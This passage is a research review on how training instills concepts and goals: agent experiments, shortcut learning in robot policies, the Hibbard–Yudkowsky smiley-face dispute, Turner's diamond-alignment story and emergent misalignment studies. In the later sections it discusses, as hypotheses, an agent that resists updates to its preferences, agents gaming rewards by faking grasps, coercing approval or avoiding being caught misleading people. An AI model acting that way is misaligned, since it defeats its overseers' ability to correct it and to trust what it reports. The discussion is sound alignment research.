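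An agent that goes by color can earn every reward in the ambiguous rooms, so L_reward alone does little to make it encode shape. But it can't predict "square" reliably unless the memory's state carries information about shape. Training therefore changes the encoder and the memory to carry that information, and the part that chooses actions gets the same state. In the terms used for image classifiers, the explanation makes shape more available, but color still predicts reward just as well. An agent could in principle predict sentences about shape while still choosing by color, though these agents mostly didn't.

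More information alone did not have this effect. In the two-dimensional version of the main learning experiment, all the agents also had to reconstruct the image they saw, which requires far more detail than a sentence does, and the agents without explanations still did poorly. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the reconstruction task, agents with explanations learned just as well. Reconstruction rewards accuracy about every pixel, whether or not that pixel matters to the choice.

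Explanations also had to fit what the agent was doing. Sentences about objects elsewhere in the room led to much slower learning, and sentences drawn from unrelated rooms gave no benefit. Giving the agent explanations as input didn't help either, and it interfered with prediction when the agent also had to predict them, presumably because the agent could copy the sentence. Lampinen and colleagues also spent half of the training episodes on single-word instructions such as "red", much like Hill's, but this did not noticeably speed up learning to find the odd one out.

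### Learning to run experiments

The people in Song's icon game could test a suspicion by fixing one feature and leaving the others to chance. Lampinen and colleagues gave their agents a similar opportunity with a magic wand that could change one object's color, shape or texture. Each episode had three practice trials and a final one, and the same single feature counted in all four. In a practice trial, an agent might turn one of four identical objects blue, pick it up and see whether it earned a point. In the final trial the agent had no wand. One object had a unique color, another a unique shape and another a unique texture, and the right choice was worth 10 points.

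Agents with explanations chose correctly in 97% of easy episodes and 90% of harder ones, where changing one object made a different object unique. Agents without explanations chose correctly in about 24% of each. The reward explanations were essential here because they linked the result of an experiment to the relevant feature.

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that agents can learn to experiment without doing any experiments during training. The agents imitated recordings of an expert that first tried each variable in a system and then used the results to reach a goal. The recordings left out every system in which variable D influenced variable E. When the agents later encountered such systems, they discovered the link through their own experiments and earned close to the best possible reward.

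Imitators also learned to use the wand, but less readily without explanations. When the ambiguous training was repeated, they again chose objects by the feature named in the explanations. Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, could apply the strategy to a feature that had never been the right one in its four examples, but only if those examples included explanations or written reasoning.

### People's descriptions as a source of bias

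In those experiments, the researchers decided which feature the sentences mentioned. Ordinary descriptions might also convey which distinctions people find natural, even when nobody has listed those distinctions. *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* (Kumar, Correa and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 4-by-4 boards of red and white tiles.

Kumar and colleagues first collected boards that matched people's expectations. A participant saw a board with one tile covered and guessed its color, assuming that a very simple rule had produced the board. The next participant received the result with another tile covered, and so on. For comparison, they trained a network to make the same guesses and used it to generate a second set of boards. The two sets had similar statistics, but only people's boards tended to contain recognizable lines and shapes.

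The agent's task was to uncover all the red tiles on a hidden board while uncovering as few white ones as possible. People did better on people's boards than on the network's boards. An agent trained on people's boards still did better on the network's, so it had evidently learned something different from what people use. Kumar and colleagues then trained other agents to predict an encoding of the hidden board as they played.

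| What the agent also predicted | Boards it did better on |
|---|---|
| Nothing | the network's |
| The board itself | no clear difference |
| Synthetic descriptions | the network's |
| People's descriptions | people's |
| Programs made of basic steps | no clear difference |
| Programs with reusable routines | people's |

The synthetic descriptions specified each board completely by listing the row and column of every red tile. People's descriptions were shorter on average and used ideas such as a "U shape". Training on people's descriptions improved performance on people's boards but worsened it on the network's boards, as we would expect from a more human bias but not from a general improvement in skill.

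A language model converted the descriptions into numbers, and it may have encoded everyday phrases better than lists of coordinates. The programs are a useful check because they contain no English, and they too produced a human-like pattern only when they included reusable routines for drawing common shapes. The test shows which boards an agent finds easy, but not which of several equally rewarded categories it would choose.

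### Robots that learn from demonstrations

These results suggest that a network that has learned a lot of language should be good at identifying the object someone means. Many current robot policies start from such a network. A vision-language-action model, for example, is pretrained on images and text, then trained further to turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements.

Most of this further training is imitation. A person or a program demonstrates the task, and training makes the demonstrated movements more likely. For a policy that assigns probabilities to actions, this is the policy gradient with a reward of 1 for every demonstrated action. The policy gets a correct answer at each step, but it doesn't try actions of its own, so it never gets a low score for reaching towards the wrong object. Demonstrations can be as ambiguous as rewards. If the arm picks up the tomato sauce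 in every recording of a scene, the recordings fit "pick up what the instruction names" and "pick up the tomato sauce in this scene" equally well.

*LangForce* (January 2026) shows that some test tasks barely require the instruction. A policy trained only on images succeeded in 44.6% of trials across 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8% for a policy that also received the instructions.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a direct cue-conflict test in *Encoded but Not in Control*. They kept a familiar scene unchanged and asked for a different object that was visible and within reach. Two of the four policies they tested were vision-language-action models. The other two, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, had also learned to predict future images. The table shows which object the robot went for.

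| Policy and setting | Requested object | Scene's usual object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

The policies did respond to language in some settings. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence, π0.5 still completed the original task 65% of the time in the scenes used above. But in another set of tasks, where one scene serves several goals, its success fell from 98% to 12%. The policy could not tell the goal from the scene alone in those tasks, so it had to use the instruction to succeed in training.

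*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) adds that such policies tend to carry out a scene's usual task even when the instruction is empty. Removing the usual object made them considerably better at following a new instruction.

### The place where the object used to be

A policy can also use the instruction and still miss the object. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six policies by moving the requested object and putting another in its place. Five almost always closed the gripper at the requested object's old location. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials.

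To find out what had led the arm there, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene the same and changed the request. Three policies went to the scene's usual target, as in Jiang's experiment. The other three, including π0.5 in most trials, went to where the newly requested object had stood in training, so for them "butter" worked more like the name of a place than of a food.

The two studies' results for π0.5 seem to conflict, since it mostly went for the scene's usual object in Jiang's test. The choice of scenes may explain the difference. If the usual object stands where the requested one stood in training, the arm moves to the same spot whether it is going for the usual object or for the requested object's old position.

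In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) trained a small policy called SmolVLA to grasp five objects, each of which appeared in three of five regions of a table. The policy therefore practiced with every object and every region, but with only 15 of the 25 combinations. On those 15, it grasped the right object in 44% of trials and ended near it in 100%. On the other ten, it never grasped the right object and ended near it in only 2% of trials, though it still grasped something in 31%.

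Placing objects anywhere on the table removed the link between object and region, but it didn't teach the policies to find the object. SmolVLA's success rate was 2% after 10,000 demonstrations and 1% after 100,000, while π0.5's rose from 4% to 6%. In most failures, the arm grasped smoothly and without hesitation at a seemingly arbitrary spot. Even with a single object on the table, SmolVLA succeeded only 15% of the time, so choosing the object was not the only difficulty.

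### Repairing the data

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found that the arrangement of varied data matters as well as the amount. They trained a real robot on two tasks, each filmed from a different camera position. When they gave it the instruction for one task but the camera position of the other, it often performed the other task. After they added demonstrations of a third task filmed from both positions, success rose from 20% to 75%, and they no longer saw the robot follow the camera position instead of the instruction.

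The third task works as a bridge. Suppose the first two tasks are equally common. The viewpoint then supplies the full 1 bit needed to tell them apart, and the instruction adds nothing. If the third task makes up half of the recordings from each viewpoint, the information that the viewpoint gives about the task is

I = H(task) − H(task | viewpoint) = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 bits

A policy that ignored the instruction could now pick the right task in only half of the recordings. The new data don't include the conflict used in the test, but in them the viewpoint no longer reliably predicts the task. Generating artificial views of each task from the other camera position also raised success, to 55%.

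Variety can make generalization worse if it is tied to the task. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but used each viewpoint for only one task. Success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero, because the viewpoint alone identified the task.

Another approach makes the visual cue harder to use during training. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called task scrubbing. A small classifier tries to identify the task from the encoded image, while training changes the image encoding to make the classifier fail. Because the encoding keeps changing, the instruction becomes a more consistent indicator of the task.

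In a simulation with two tasks filmed from very different viewpoints, scrubbing raised the success rate of a policy called π0 on crossed combinations of task and viewpoint from 0% to 48%. The share of trials in which π0 followed the viewpoint fell from 99% to zero. In a test on a real robot, the color of a cup and a towel in the background had both indicated during training where to put the cup. With scrubbing, a version of SmolVLA went from always following these cues to always following the instruction, although this test used one trained copy of each policy.

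The method was less reliable with π0.5, where it worked for two of three seeds and lowered success on the original combinations from 66% to 45%. It also needs task labels, and Gerigk and colleagues tried it only with pairs of tasks. Policies trained on the same data differed a lot in susceptibility, so the data alone do not determine which cue a policy follows.

These repairs address cues that somebody has already identified. *RoboFollow* (2026), a benchmark with scenes designed to require the instruction, found that performance still dropped sharply after very small changes to the scene or wording, and that existing remedies were insufficient.

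### Having the concept without acting on it

Robot training might have caused these failures by erasing the pretrained network's knowledge of objects. To check, Jiang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the encoded instructions inside π0.5 and GR00T. The classifiers identified the requested object almost perfectly, even though the policies usually picked up a different one. This shows that the instruction's content was still present, but not that the policy could find the object in the image.

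Zhang and colleagues tested this in π0.5 by moving an object and measuring the network's attention, the mechanism by which one part of a network draws information from another. Attention from the object's name followed the object to its new position, but the arm usually went to the old one. π0 made the same mistake, but its attention didn't follow the object, so the mistake can have different causes.

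They then blocked two routes from the instruction to the arm, one at a time. The first passes through the image, where the name can pick out the matching object. The second goes straight from the words to the movement. By a stricter count that excluded lucky hits, the intact policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route increased it to 64. The policy was therefore already using information about the object's position, but a remembered movement usually overrode it. With objects in their familiar places, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the arm reached the target in 199 of 200 trials. Nothing in ordinary training had favored one route over the other.

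Strengthening the first route and suppressing the second, without retraining, let π0.5 reach 53% of moved objects on a larger test, up from 22%. Success at the whole task rose from 17% to 41%, and performance on the original tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. The adjustment didn't help with barbecue sauce, whose name had never reliably picked out the right object.

Newer general-purpose models can do better when their actions are checked against explicit goals. *LEAP* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on tasks with rearranged objects or changed targets. When the model moved the robot arm directly, it succeeded in 48% of cases overall and in none of the longest tasks. Another version executed only actions that satisfied every stated goal and gave the model one chance to replan. It succeeded in 84% of the longest tasks. The two versions also controlled the arm differently, so the checks may not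 account for the whole improvement.

Gerigk's policies show the reverse of Jiang's result. After scrubbing, a new classifier could still identify the task from the encoded image, but the policies had largely stopped acting on that cue. A model can therefore encode a concept, right or misleading, without acting on it. If the farmer found "crop" encoded in the farm agent's network, he or she still could not tell whether the agent would walk past the plastic wheat.

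## Smiles and diamonds: the dispute over what a powerful agent would value

The agents and robots in these experiments could choose only among objects the experimenter provided. A much more capable agent could make new objects, including some that fit its learned category but that nobody would want. Two thought experiments, one about smiles and one about diamonds, present opposing views of what such an agent would pursue.

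### A galaxy of smiley faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed giving machines emotions to guide their learning, rather than fixed laws, which he thought would always be ambiguous. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this learned ability permanently into more complex machines, as the source of reward and punishment. Hibbard also warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because that might reward it for causing the deaths of unhappy people.

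Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, argued that such a machine could end up filling the galaxy with smiley faces the size of molecules. His argument has four premises:

1. Labeled examples of smiles fit many categories, and some of those categories include molecular smiley faces.
2. The category a machine learns depends on its inductive biases, which may not match people's.
3. People use their values to decide what should count as a smile, and the labels can't convey values that played no part in the labeling.
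4. A superintelligent machine could create things that never occurred in its training, in enormous numbers.

There are far more possible categories here than on the farm, where four new objects allowed sixteen. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. The number of ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles is 2 raised to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

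Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with an old story that he says may not be true. Researchers trained a network to detect camouflaged tanks in photographs of forest, and it correctly classified 100 photographs they had held back. It then did no better than chance on the Pentagon's photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

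Yudkowsky calls "smile" an unnatural category here, because its boundary depends on complicated human values. He compares it to the boundary between life and death. A machine could not learn from labeled pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece whether switching off life support is murder. Nobody there was on life support, so the labels would reflect none of the moral considerations it raises.

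Yudkowsky adds that a perfect recognizer wouldn't solve the problem either. A machine that recognized exactly the expressions Hibbard would call smiles could still earn its reward by wiring people's faces into permanent smiles. Unlike the molecular smiley faces, which would result from learning the wrong category, this failure would result from rewarding the wrong thing.

### Hibbard's reply

The two had already argued about this in June 2006, after Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter containing the smiley-face example. In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using networks like the one in the tank story. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recognizer that was more accurate than people and would not be fooled by smiley faces. Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) adds that the example contradicts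 itself, because its machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but can't distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human one.

In the same email thread, Yudkowsky (2006) agreed that a superintelligence could distinguish them, but said the issue was whether it would put them in different classes. The farm agent could likewise see every difference between plastic wheat and ripe wheat and still collect both. The charge of contradiction therefore doesn't refute the argument, which requires only that the machine classify things differently from people.

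Hibbard had published a better answer in 2004, a design that replaced the permanent recognizer with one that kept learning. It would be rewarded when the people it currently recognized agreed with its classifications. In an email of June 15, 2006, Hibbard argued that people agree about classifications well enough to understand one another, and that almost everyone would agree that a molecular smiley face is not a human. A sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to classify as they do. He conceded that people disagree about some cases, and that no machine could match everyone.

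Yudkowsky thought the same problem would recur, because the machine would also have to learn from examples what counts as agreement. It might count tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement. The revised design still has an advantage over the original, because people could object if the machine made a few smiley faces, and their objections would provide the conflicting examples that ambiguous training lacks. This would help only if people noticed in time and the machine still accepted correction.

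### What newer networks change

Yudkowsky compared Hibbard's proposal to building a chess program by training a network on winning and losing sequences of moves. Networks have since learned to play chess from records of games, and the leading chess program, Stockfish, uses a network to evaluate positions. Alex Turner, who wrote the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about inductive biases. The number of possible categories matters little if networks reliably favor the ones people use. Turner also asked a language model about the molecular smiley faces, and it answered as a person would.

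The answer is evidence that a network can learn this kind of category from examples. It is weaker evidence about new cases, because people have discussed this one online since 2006. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, makes a similar point about science fiction. The internet contains so many strange scenarios, and reactions to them, that one that seems exotic may still resemble the training data.

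A model can also understand a category without pursuing it. A machine that wanted only high ratings from people would give the same answer about smiley faces, because people would rate that answer highly. Sharing people's concepts, which Rane and colleagues call concept alignment, is therefore only part of what Hibbard's machine would need. Training would also have to connect the right concept to the machine's behavior.

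### Rewarding an agent near diamonds

Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, describes how that connection might form. In the story, fairly simple training produces a powerful agent that makes a great many diamonds. Turner uses diamonds as the goal instead of human values because they are much easier to specify. The story tests whether training can instill a chosen goal, so it counts as a success even though the agent kills everyone. Turner expects many of the details to be wrong but thinks the general plan could work.

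A large network first learns to predict images and text that include many diamonds. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. The robot starts to earn reward for going near diamonds only after this training.

If the network already has an internal signal for "diamond nearby", a small change in the weights can link that signal to its ability to walk towards things. Turner expects early training to produce a rule such as "if there is a diamond nearby, approach it". Turner calls this kind of learned influence on decisions a shard.

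The rewards would also fit "gems", "shiny things" and "objects", so the trainers swap in other things and penalize the robot for approaching them.

| Object in front of the robot | Reward for approaching | Category the example counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | positive | none of these |
| Sapphire | negative | gems |
| Five chairs | negative | objects in general |
| White shiny object | negative | shiny things |
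| Small object | negative | small things |

The tasks then become harder, with mazes and chess games that each end at a diamond. The diamond shard helps earn every reward, so every success strengthens it. Turner expects this to leave little signal for a rival concept to develop, which is an example of gradient starvation. Eventually the agent understands its own training well enough to foresee that some updates would make it care less about diamonds. It prevents those updates because they would lead to fewer diamonds.

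The argument depends on four premises:

- The network has a concept of diamonds close to people's before the rewards begin.
- Early rewards attach to that concept and not to a similar one.
- The preference survives while the agent becomes more capable.
- The agent then protects the preference, and still makes many diamonds after reconciling it with its other preferences.

### Natural abstractions

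Turner bases the claim that the network would have a human-like concept of diamonds on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is associated with John Wentworth. According to this hypothesis, the structure of the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so very different learners will learn many of the same ones. A diamond contains a huge number of atoms, but a short summary of its size, shape, hardness and position is enough to predict most of what it will do, so a person and a network would both benefit from learning that summary.

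If the hypothesis is right, the trainers don't need to specify how pure a diamond must be or which arrangements of atoms qualify. The agent would aim for typical diamonds, as people do without knowing an exact definition. Turner cites the study *Let's Agree to Agree*, which found that networks of different designs learn the examples in common datasets in a similar order. That fits the hypothesis, but two networks could learn examples in the same order using different concepts. The researchers also built synthetic datasets in which the pattern disappeared.

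The concepts that are useful to a network also depend on what it observes. The yellow-line agents seem to have learned categories based on color channels, but they had seen only mazes, so they are weak evidence about a network trained on much of the world's images and text.

Several similar concepts may all be natural. "Things that pass for diamonds" is a useful category too, because people use convincing fakes in much the same jewelry as real stones.

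### Objections to the diamond proposal

An agent may learn from the pattern of its trainers' mistakes. If the trainers sometimes reward it for approaching a convincing fake, "looks like a diamond" predicts the rewards better than "diamond" does. The agent can learn this without understanding how people assign rewards. In one well-known case, a robot trained on human feedback learned to hold its gripper in front of a ball so that the robot seemed to be grasping the ball.

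Turner replies that the agent would already have a concept of diamonds when the rewards began, but would never have seen anyone reward it. An occasional mistake would slightly strengthen an unwanted influence, and the agent could still end up with a powerful diamond shard. A trainer who rewarded cut diamonds more reliably than uncut ones might produce an agent that somewhat preferred cut diamonds. But rewarding fakes is more dangerous than failing to reward some real diamonds, because each rewarded fake favors the lookalike concept over the diamond concept.

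The bit-counting theory of Marty and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If the trainers wrongly reward a fake in 2% of trials, the diamond rule needs about 0.14 bits of correction per trial and the lookalike rule needs none. Turner imagines between 50 and 1,000 early trials. The lookalike rule would need 7 fewer bits over 50 trials and 141 fewer over 1,000, so its advantage is much smaller if the early phase is short. Later tasks would add to that advantage if they included rewarded fakes. The theory describes classifiers that have trained for long enough to use their data, so it may not predict what an agent learns in its first few trials.

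The proposed rewards are for going near diamonds, which is a different goal from making more of them. An agent that wanted to be close to diamonds might never think of making any, and might even dislike diamonds that were far away. The trainers could avoid this by rewarding increases in the total amount of diamond. Turner agrees that they could add diamond-making to the tasks, but expects an agent with a drive to acquire diamonds to want to make them anyway, since people often want things they have never been rewarded for.

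Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that training is unlikely to produce the targets Turner hopes to instill. In his view, training that stays focused on diamonds produces an unintelligent robot that walks towards them. If the tasks require thought, the rewards also strengthen other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Any goal related to diamonds is likely to split into several, such as seeking glitter, stylishly cut stones or closeness to diamonds.

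Soares expects these goals to change once the agent can reflect on them, and the strongest one might not survive. For example, someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group but feel slightly uneasy about it, and may decide on reflection that the unease was right. An agent could likewise resolve the conflicts among its goals in a way that leads it to fill the universe with something other than diamond.

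Turner replies that harder tasks can still end at a diamond, and that an agent can have other goals besides diamonds. If diamonds strongly influence its decisions when it starts to revise its own goals, it will reject revisions that lead to fewer diamonds. Turner calls shards "contingent" rather than unnatural, because they do arise in people. The story also doesn't require an agent that maximizes diamonds, which Turner considers a much harder and less natural target. Turner concedes that the diamond shard may not form properly, and names this as one of the main ways the plan could fail.

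In a comment on Turner's essay, one reader questions how much influence early training would have, because very large networks may strengthen every concept that fits the rewards instead of building on whichever worked first. The reader also finds it too good to be true that any remaining dependence on early training would be just what alignment needs. Turner replies that this is no reason to think it false, since human learning may have the same useful property.

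### Changing desires too little or too much

Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, asks how long rewards should keep changing what an agent wants. Byrnes imagines a future agent with two learning processes, one that updates its beliefs about the world and one that updates its desires to match the reward more closely. The agent has to keep updating its beliefs to be useful, but its designers could pause or limit changes to its desires.

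If an agent's desires keep changing, the agent learns to exploit mistakes in the reward. For example, an agent rewarded for people's approval might kidnap their families to make them approve. If the desires stop changing too soon, the agent keeps whatever it wanted at the time, which could depend on its inductive biases, its training environment and perhaps the random seed.

Each of Hibbard's two designs carries one of these opposite risks. A permanent recognizer could never learn that molecular smiley faces don't count, while one that kept learning from agreement might teach the machine to obtain agreement by any means. Turner's agent would limit its own updates, much as someone might avoid cigarettes to keep from wanting them. Limiting updates would protect a good diamond shard, but it would equally protect a preference for fake diamonds.

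Stopping training early would work well if agents learned the intended goal before the reward's mistakes, but Byrnes doubts that they would. An agent might learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because people get annoyed as soon as they catch it. Both rules require a model of what the other person believes, so the honest rule isn't obviously simpler. On a farm where color is the easiest cue, stopping early would likewise preserve the wrong category.

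Even a suitable desire could go wrong later, because the concept behind it changes as the agent learns more. Byrnes calls this the problem of concept extrapolation and considers it the greater danger of updating desires too little. When people ask whether some strange future would be an example of human flourishing, they check whether it seems good to them. Their moral reactions largely determine how the concept applies to new cases, even if the answer seems to follow from the concept alone. This is close to Yudkowsky's account of unnatural categories. An agent without human social instincts would not have these reactions.

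A reader commenting on Byrnes's essay says that Claude models already reason about somewhat unfamiliar cases using moral intuitions from text and later training. The reader also argues that much human morality comes from culture, which a machine can learn. Compassion for strangers in distant countries, for example, may come more from ideas than from instinct.

Designers could instead give the agent a goal so precise that new knowledge wouldn't change its meaning. But Byrnes knows of no goal that would stay precise in every future the agent could create, be safe to pursue single-mindedly, and help protect society from dangerous AI. The natural abstraction hypothesis may not help, because new technology can change which concepts are natural.

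Byrnes argues that human compassion suggests an agent could update its desires selectively. In this account, people learn compassion from direct contact with others, and the learning pauses when nobody is there. They can therefore care about an absent friend without gradually learning that it is safe to betray absent friends. Byrnes doesn't offer a finished design for a machine that works this way.

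### Which premises the experiments test

The maze experiments directly support two of Yudkowsky's premises, that the same training fits many categories and that inductive biases help determine which one is learned. Few of the experiments test his claim about categories that depend on human values, because most used colors, shapes or everyday objects. The moral-choice experiment by Wynn and colleagues comes closest. It provides some evidence that a learner with suitable biases can learn a moral distinction from a few examples, although all the actions were familiar.

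The robot experiments are a reason for caution about Turner's argument, because they show that having a concept doesn't ensure that training will attach to it. But those robots learned from demonstrations, which usually lacked contrasts like the sapphire and the chairs. Contrasts helped in the coin and cheese experiments, though some needed far more of them than others. Turner also suggests placing a label that reads "diamond" under the stone, so that the network's diamond concept is more active when the reward arrives. Naming a feature in explanations worked for Lampinen and colleagues, but their agents had to predict those explanations, while Turner's agent would only see the label.

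Brown and Young found that the agents' values persisted, which supports part of Turner's argument. But the features in the mazes stayed the same throughout, so the experiment did not test whether a preference survives when the agent's understanding of diamonds changes. It also did not test whether a more capable agent would protect what it values, because none of these agents could recognize that training was changing its preferences or act to prevent it.

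Late-2026 studies of language models also measure how far the effects of narrow training spread, though they concern behavioral traits instead of objects. Fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice, for example, can make it give unsafe answers on other subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that the rate of unsafe answers in the trained subject predicts the rate in another, and that the relationship follows roughly the same line for most of the five models they tested. Training only the last few layers reduced the spread of unsafe answers, but not of flattery. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, compared 120 fine-tuned models and found that behavior spread more widely when the training prompt evoked a persona close to the model's default one. Researchers disagree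 about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists several explanations, including a hidden misaligned persona and the intent that the training data imply. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites a finding that broad misalignment is a more stable solution than a narrow fault and fits the training data better. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that researchers should explain the effect through the training data instead of attributing human-like personas to models.
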